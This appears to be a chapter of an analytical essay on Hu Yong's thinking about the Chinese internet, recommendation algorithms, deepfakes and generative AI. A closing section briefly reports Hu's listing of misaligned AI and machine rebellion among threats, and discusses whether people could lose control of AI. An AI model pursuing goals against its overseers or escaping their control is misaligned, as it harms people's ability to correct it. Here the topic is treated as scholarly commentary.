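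A public sphere is a space where private people discuss matters of common concern. Censorship is an obstacle to it, and so is people's inability to hold such discussions. The editors of *Twenty-First Century*, introducing the issue that carried Hu's 2009 article, pointed to a companion study of Chinese forums that found political opinion there both diverse and extreme. Hu Chunzheng (2014) went as far as to title an article *我国互联网上的“公共领域”尚未形成* ("A 'public sphere' has not yet formed on China's internet").

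Hu Yong acknowledged that online argument was bad. In 2005 he complained of childish and extreme remarks and of users who had not learned to settle questions by reasoning. He defended it on the grounds that people learn to speak by speaking, and in the Twitter interview he said the better informed had a duty to start more conversations. This defence is reasonable for people who have just begun to speak in public, but it assumes that nobody profits from the shouting, and it gets weaker each year the shouting continues.

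Large companies had an interest in how people behaved online, and Hu had only a weak answer to their power. In November 2010 Tencent, which owned the messaging service QQ, was in a dispute with the security-software company Qihoo 360 and forced users to choose between the two companies' programs. Hu told Peking University's news site that users should abandon companies that ignored their interests. He conceded that Chinese users found it very hard to organise, and contrasted them with Americans who had taken Google to court over privacy. But QQ had some 700 million registered accounts by Li's count, and anyone who left would have lost touch with friends who stayed. Hu was right that users needed legal rights. Without them, he was asking individuals to give up those contacts to punish a company that their leaving would hardly affect.

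### Recommendation and the information cocoon

Hu had at least seen that control can work without prohibition. Quoting the philosopher Michel Foucault in the 2009 Twitter interview, he said that power also works by producing pleasure and knowledge, and that people should remember Aldous Huxley as well as George Orwell. In an April 2026 interview with the Chinese magazine *New Weekly* (新周刊), he applied that worry to algorithmic recommendation, arguing that such systems feed private behaviour into public streams of content, turn attention into something companies can trade, and harden the divisions between groups.

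The first of these points revises the 2009 argument. Tan and Wu each decided to publish something, even if they misjudged the audience. A person who watches a video about debt to the end, or returns to it at two in the morning, has published nothing, yet the system can use that behaviour to decide what to show them and others like them. By Hu's test of privacy, this is worse than blogging, because a blogger can delete a post, but few people know which of their habits a platform has recorded, let alone how to withdraw them.

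Selling users' attention also undermines his old defence of noise. If a platform earns more when people stay longer, and quarrels keep them there, it has little reason to help them move beyond quarrelling.

Hu's claim about divisions is the least certain of the three. It resembles the common fear of the "information cocoon", a term that the American legal scholar Cass Sunstein used in *Infotopia* (2006) for something close to Negroponte's "Daily Me". The fear combines two claims, that recommendation narrows what people see and that this narrowing divides them. The evidence for each is different.

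There is some support for narrowing. In *Human–AI adaptive dynamics drives the emergence of information cocoons* (2023), Jinghua Piao and colleagues found a loss of diversity in data from real platforms. They attributed it to a loop in which software offers more of what people have liked and people respond to what it offers, so people's choices contribute to the narrowing along with the software.

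Experiments on political division have produced different results. Brendan Nyhan and colleagues, in *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (2023), cut content from like-minded sources in American users' feeds by about a third for three months around the 2020 election. They found no measurable effect on political attitudes. Tiziano Piccardi and colleagues, in *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2025), instead moved hostile partisan posts up or down in users' feeds on X for ten days before the 2024 election. Feelings towards the opposing party shifted by about two points on a hundred-point scale.

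Hostility in the feed may therefore matter more than sameness, which would fit Hu's account of traded attention better than it fits the image of a cocoon. But both experiments were short and took place in a two-party country with competitive elections. Neither could measure the effects of years of recommendations, or what happens on Chinese platforms, where the state also influences what people see.

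## From internet studies to warnings about AI

Hu had lost much of his faith in the internet before ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. By 2011 he was calling the political promise of microblogs a fantasy. One of three books he published in 2023 is titled 全球开放互联网的歧途, roughly "How the Global Open Internet Went Astray". When he turned to generative AI, he was therefore already worried about the power of a few companies and about people who let software choose for them.

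### Two migrations

In June 2023 Hu drew on these books for an essay in *Twenty-First Century*, which had published his articles about blogs. He wrote that a small elite longed to emigrate, outwards to other planets or inwards to virtual worlds.

The outward migration began with the space flights of 2021. Richard Branson reached the edge of space on his own company's craft nine days before Jeff Bezos did the same, and Elon Musk's SpaceX sent four civilians around the Earth for three days. Critics said the money was needed on Earth. The head of the World Food Programme had estimated that $6 billion, about 2 per cent of Musk's wealth, would save 41 million people from starvation that year. Hu took this criticism seriously but did not find it decisive, because the Earth will always have urgent problems and it would be too late to prepare once an extinction was under way. He objected more to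 letting one or two billionaires design the future for everyone else.

The inward migration was to the "metaverse", a shared virtual environment that Mark Zuckerberg promoted when he renamed Facebook "Meta" in October 2021. Hu guessed that Zuckerberg cared less about the new market than about creating a world where everyone had to use his currency and obey his rules. Hu recalled that in Neal Stephenson's *Snow Crash* (1992), the novel in which the metaverse first appeared, the hero owns expensive virtual property but lives in a shipping container.

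Hu connected the migrations to two schools of thought. Transhumanists want people to use technology to overcome their natural limits, for example by slowing ageing or uploading minds to computers. Posthumanists reject the idea that humans are the centre of everything and stress what people share with other species. Hu also used posthumanism in a technological sense, to mean a state in which people and intelligent machines have merged so far that a being's body no longer matters, only how it processes information. He contrasted the transhumanist wish to enlarge human existence without limit with the posthumanist wish to stop giving it special value.

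Hu argued that life in a Mars colony or a virtual world would lead to alienation, inevitably so according to the journal editors' summary. He took his reasoning from the political philosopher Hannah Arendt, who opened *The Human Condition* (1958) with the launch of the first satellite. She wondered why people wanted to escape the only place they knew of where they could breathe and walk without artificial help. Both a Mars colony and a virtual world would be entirely artificial. Hu thought that people living in them would encounter only what they had designed, lose any notion of fate, and become designed objects themselves, with less humanity and less variety.

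"Inevitably" is too strong. Most city dwellers already live among things other people designed, and they have not become objects. Colonists on Mars would hardly escape fate either, since a failed seal could kill them. A posthumanist who values human dependence on other species has good reason to stay on Earth. Hu cited the literary scholar N. Katherine Hayles for the idea that the body would become a fashion accessory, but Hayles called that outcome her nightmare.

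His argument about ownership is better. He says that people who live in a world run by a company must accept its rules, however natural or artificial that world is. Tencent's users faced a mild version of this in the QQ dispute of 2010.

Hu ended with a distinction from the Brazilian philosopher Roberto Unger. People can become more godlike by breaking through limits, creating more and freeing themselves from the past. They should not try to become eternal, all-knowing or complete, because mortality makes people strive, ignorance saves them from arrogance, and incompleteness makes them need one another. By this test, a drug that let an old painter keep working would be welcome, but uploading her mind so she could live for ever would not. Hu kept the idea of two migrations, telling the *Beijing News* in July 2026 that humanity would eventually see both, one to space and one inward.

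### Bias, formulaic stories and the "age of no facts"

Early in 2024, Hu and Liu Chunyi, a colleague at Peking University, published a paper on the dangers of generative AI. They described a shift from content made by users to content made by AI. The shift matters because Hu's hopes for online debate in *The Rising Cacophony* rested on large numbers of people writing for themselves. If a few models write much of what people post, the posts could express a narrower range of views even if there are as many of them as before.

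Liu and Hu first took ChatGPT's bias as proof that technology is not neutral. In an article for *China Youth Daily*, Hu (2025) explained that such bias arises because people believe data cannot lie, and so overlook the social prejudices of those who selected the data and built the model. The point is sound but very general. Developers choose the texts a model learns from and then train it to prefer some answers to others, so it will have some slant, but we can't infer from this what the slant is or whether it is worse than a newspaper's.

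Liu and Hu called the second danger "narrative rigidity" (叙事僵死). A model needs a huge stock of existing stories, and if it only recombines them, its own stories become formulaic. They compared the result to the "eight-legged essay", the rigid form that candidates had to follow in imperial China's civil service examinations.

The literary scholar Nan Fan (2025) made a related argument in *语言与经验* ("Language and experience"). He wrote that a language model works from the statistical relations between words, so its texts echo other texts and don't come from lived experience. He also wrote that a model could not report on events in the outside world as they happened, but this claim is out of date now that AI assistants can search the news.

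Recombination alone can't explain rigidity, since human novelists also learn from existing stories. The eight-legged essay suggests a better explanation. People wrote these essays alike because the same examiners marked them all. AI companies similarly train their models towards answers that raters prefer, and millions of people use the same few models.

Huang Jun, a university lecturer whose article appeared on the same page of *China Youth Daily*, complained that theses his students generated with AI were full of empty, repetitive phrases. He also cited a 2024 survey of more than 3,000 students at 13 Chinese universities, in which about 53 per cent of undergraduates used generative AI "often" or "always" to study. Between 30 and 40 per cent said they copied its text directly.

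This makes it likely that AI makes student writing more uniform, but doesn't prove it. A lecturer who notices dull AI essays can't count the good ones he missed. A proper test would compare how similar students' essays are to each other when written with AI and without it. Even if AI improved every essay, it could still make them more alike.

The third danger was that deepfakes, realistic fake images or recordings made with AI, would leave people with no agreed facts. In *AI-Driven Disinformation*, also from 2024, Hu described how this might happen. AI makes false content cheaper to produce and automates its spread through fake accounts and targeted messages. People then lose trust even in facts they could verify, and begin to doubt that anything in public life is true. This doubt can do harm even if nobody believes the fakes, because a politician caught on camera can dismiss real footage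 as AI-generated.

Zhang Rui and Xiao Yi had a less gloomy view in *深度伪造与国际政治的新图像时代* (2025) ("Deepfakes and a new image era in international politics"). They sorted deepfakes into propaganda, entertainment, criticism and deception, and argued that only the deceptive ones are mainly meant to mislead. Their example of an attack was a deepfake of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, announcing his country's surrender. Hackers got it onto Ukrainian television in March 2022, but Ukraine went on fighting.

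A smaller case appeared beside Hu's article in *China Youth Daily*. In 2025, a picture of a moss-covered statue of the monk Xuanzang, outside a famous pagoda in Xi'an, spread widely online. The temple confirmed that the picture was made with AI and did not match the real statue. People could still learn the truth because someone they trusted could check the statue. Hu's remedies depend on this kind of checking. He wanted platforms to act as gatekeepers and news organisations to supply more reliable information, which would be pointless in a true "age of no facts".

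The phrase therefore exaggerates, but the danger is real wherever reporters can't check the facts. When officials restricted coverage of the Shalan school flood in 2005, the public lacked facts even though no deepfakes were involved. Neither case shows whether deepfakes have lowered trust in general, since people have many other reasons to distrust the news. Researchers would have to follow the same people over time and separate the effect of deepfakes from those other reasons.

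### Computation and judgment

Hu's most philosophical argument about AI is in another 2024 paper, *Seeing Oneself in Artificial Intelligence*. Hu wrote that since the mathematician Alan Turing, people have tended to describe machines as if they had human minds. This anthropomorphism rests on the assumption that brains and computers are alike. People who accept it start to treat a prediction as a decision and a large dataset as knowledge, social experience and cultural commitment, and they then let calculation replace judgment.

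In lending, for example, a model can estimate how likely a borrower is to repay, but the bank must still decide how much risk is acceptable, whether it is fair to use the borrower's postcode, and what it owes to someone it refuses. If the bank treats this estimate as the decision, it makes those choices without thinking about them.

Hu is probably wrong about the main cause. A bank can prefer scores without any theory of the brain, because scores are cheap and consistent and give managers something to blame. Correcting the analogy would leave these incentives in place. But his warning is still good, and it has a long history. In 1976 the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum subtitled his book *Computer Power and Human Reason* "From Judgment to Calculation".

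Hu proposed describing intelligence as taking many forms, without using humans as the only model, and treating AI as a "socio-technical" construct. That means examining the code as well as the people who wrote the training texts, those who chose the software's goals, and those who act on its output.

AI's recent success in mathematics makes one version of his distinction untenable. AI systems have proved conjectures that mathematicians had failed to prove for generations, and computers have checked the proofs step by step. Checking a proof is calculation, but finding one was supposed to take judgment, because a mathematician must sense which of countless approaches is worth trying. Computers have judgment if it means the ability to find a good approach to a hard problem.

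Hu's best reply would be that by judgment he meant decisions that have no agreed standard of correctness and that someone has to answer for, such as whether a court should release a prisoner or a newspaper should publish a secret. Mathematics differs because everyone can agree on what counts as a correct proof. He could add that mathematicians wrote the earlier work from which the systems learned and defined the rules for checking proofs, which fits his view of AI as a social construct.

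This reply keeps the distinction but bases it on who should have the authority to decide and whom the public can hold to account, rather than on what people can do and machines can't. A model may well give better advice than a tired judge, but on these grounds people could reasonably keep some decisions for themselves even if machines made fewer mistakes.

### Data literacy as resistance

The *China Youth Daily* article of October 2025 turned these ideas into advice for the public. Data literacy used to mean reading charts and using statistics. Hu argued that people must now also ask where data come from, whose interests an algorithm serves and whose voices it leaves out. He wanted schools to combine technical skill with the ability to spot bias, concern for privacy and fairness, and practice in using AI thoughtfully.

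He warned of an "intelligent ignorance", in which people solve problems with AI without knowing how it works. AI tutors and coding assistants let beginners analyse data quickly, but beginners may learn to get results without learning the principles. The warning is too broad as stated, because people can use technology well without understanding it, as most drivers do with engines. The ignorance matters when users can't tell that a result is wrong, so a student who uses AI to run an unsuitable statistical test is at greater risk than one who asks it to tidy a table.

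Hu also wrote in an official newspaper that AI had concentrated power in large technology companies and state institutions, so even highly skilled citizens might be unable to refuse what was done with their data.

It also weakens the case for literacy as a remedy. If skilled citizens can't refuse, teaching more people the same skills won't let them refuse either. Hu answered that citizens should join debates about data policy and challenge unfair algorithms, which he called a literacy of "resistance". But he did not propose a right to refuse automated decisions or a body to hear appeals, so his answer, like his advice to QQ's users in 2010, left most of the work to individuals.

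### From the net to the stream

Hu went from embracing the internet to being wary of AI, a change described in the title of 新京报书评周刊's *北大教授胡泳：为何从拥抱互联网到警惕 AI？* (2026), a clip from his interview with the *Beijing News* book review. His writing suggests that his view changed mainly because he expected the internet to spread power out in 2009, but by 2025 thought AI was concentrating it.

In the same interview, Hu described the technical side of this change, saying that the "net" no longer exists and that the mobile internet belongs to a "stream era". Readers used to follow links between blogs and homepages, but in a stream, software brings them the next item.

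In his April 2026 interview with *New Weekly*, Hu used the phrase "active passivity" to describe users of Douyin, the Chinese sister app of TikTok. They open the app and swipe through it by choice, but the software picks each video. The phrase is more accurate than calling them passive, because the software also uses every swipe to decide what to offer next. The phrase would be even more convincing if users with an easy alternative, such as a feed of only the accounts they follow, seldom chose it.

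*北大教授胡泳：愿意接受 AI 演员的我们，早已被算法长期驯化* (2026), another *Beijing News* clip, applies the idea to AI. According to its title, algorithms long ago tamed those of us who are willing to accept AI actors. But audiences accepted cartoons long before algorithms recommended videos to them, so people can like artificial performers without being tamed in this way.

Hu also told *New Weekly* that he preferred search engines to AI assistants. PageRank, the method on which Google built its search engine, scores pages by their links, though the interview describes it as a measure of how relevant a page is to keywords. Each page passes its score on in equal shares to the pages it links to, so a link from an important page counts for more, especially if that page has few other links. The mistake matters because people made those links by choosing what was worth reading. PageRank's calculation relied on millions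 of these human judgments, which makes early Google a poor example of computation replacing judgment.

The best argument for search engines is that they leave users to compare sources. This argument was stronger when chatbots answered from their training data alone. Assistants now search the web and cite pages, so a careful user can check the sources. But an assistant still selects and summarises before the user sees anything, and a busy person may never open a link. This hardly matters when looking up a train time, but Hu's preference for search engines is still reasonable for a disputed question, provided the user reads more than the first result.

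Another question is who controls the assistants. Zhang Hongzhong (2025), in *大模型发展背景下的信息传播结构变迁与传播学科思考* ("Structural changes in information dissemination"), divided the past thirty years into three stages: information was centralised on the early web, social media decentralised it, and AI platforms are now centralising it again as people turn to assistants to find things out. This supports Hu's worry about power, though Hu would probably say that the big social media companies had already begun the centralising.

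In these interviews, Hu proposes cultural remedies. He spoke to *New Weekly* of a "non-computational space", which presumably means a part of life that software does not measure or rank. A person can make such a space by leaving a phone at home, but an employee whose company scores her work would need a rule or a union. Hu has also made an installation of a thinker built from chips, which gives physical form to the analogy between brain and computer that he criticised in 2024. A visitor could take it as a joke about the analogy or as an example of it. Hu told the *Beijing News* that the hard problems of the next decade would need answers from the humanities and social sciences.

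### Loss of control and catastrophic risk

Hu has said little about the possibility that people could lose control of AI. In the 2023 essay, he listed "misaligned" AI, meaning AI whose goals differ from those of people, among the century's threats to human survival. He also noted in passing that humans would control everything in their artificial worlds only if the machines had not rebelled.

The essay's longest passage on the subject describes radicals who see the victory of robots as a necessary step in evolution. It ends with the claim that intelligent machines will one day surpass all humans and that the end of civilisation is "not entirely impossible". It is unclear whether this is Hu's own view or the radicals'.

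He also quoted a 2014 article by the physicist Stephen Hawking and colleagues. In his translation, AI's long-term impact depends on whether it can control everything, but the original English is "whether it can be controlled at all". Hawking was asking whether people could keep control of AI, which they could lose even if the AI controlled very little.

Hu did not explain how a system might escape control, how likely this was or what developers should do about it. He answered with Arendt's view that the use of science is a political question, too important to leave to scientists or professional politicians, and added that it is also an ethical one. In his 2025 article, he asks readers to resist the power of companies and state institutions, but does not discuss AI escaping human control.
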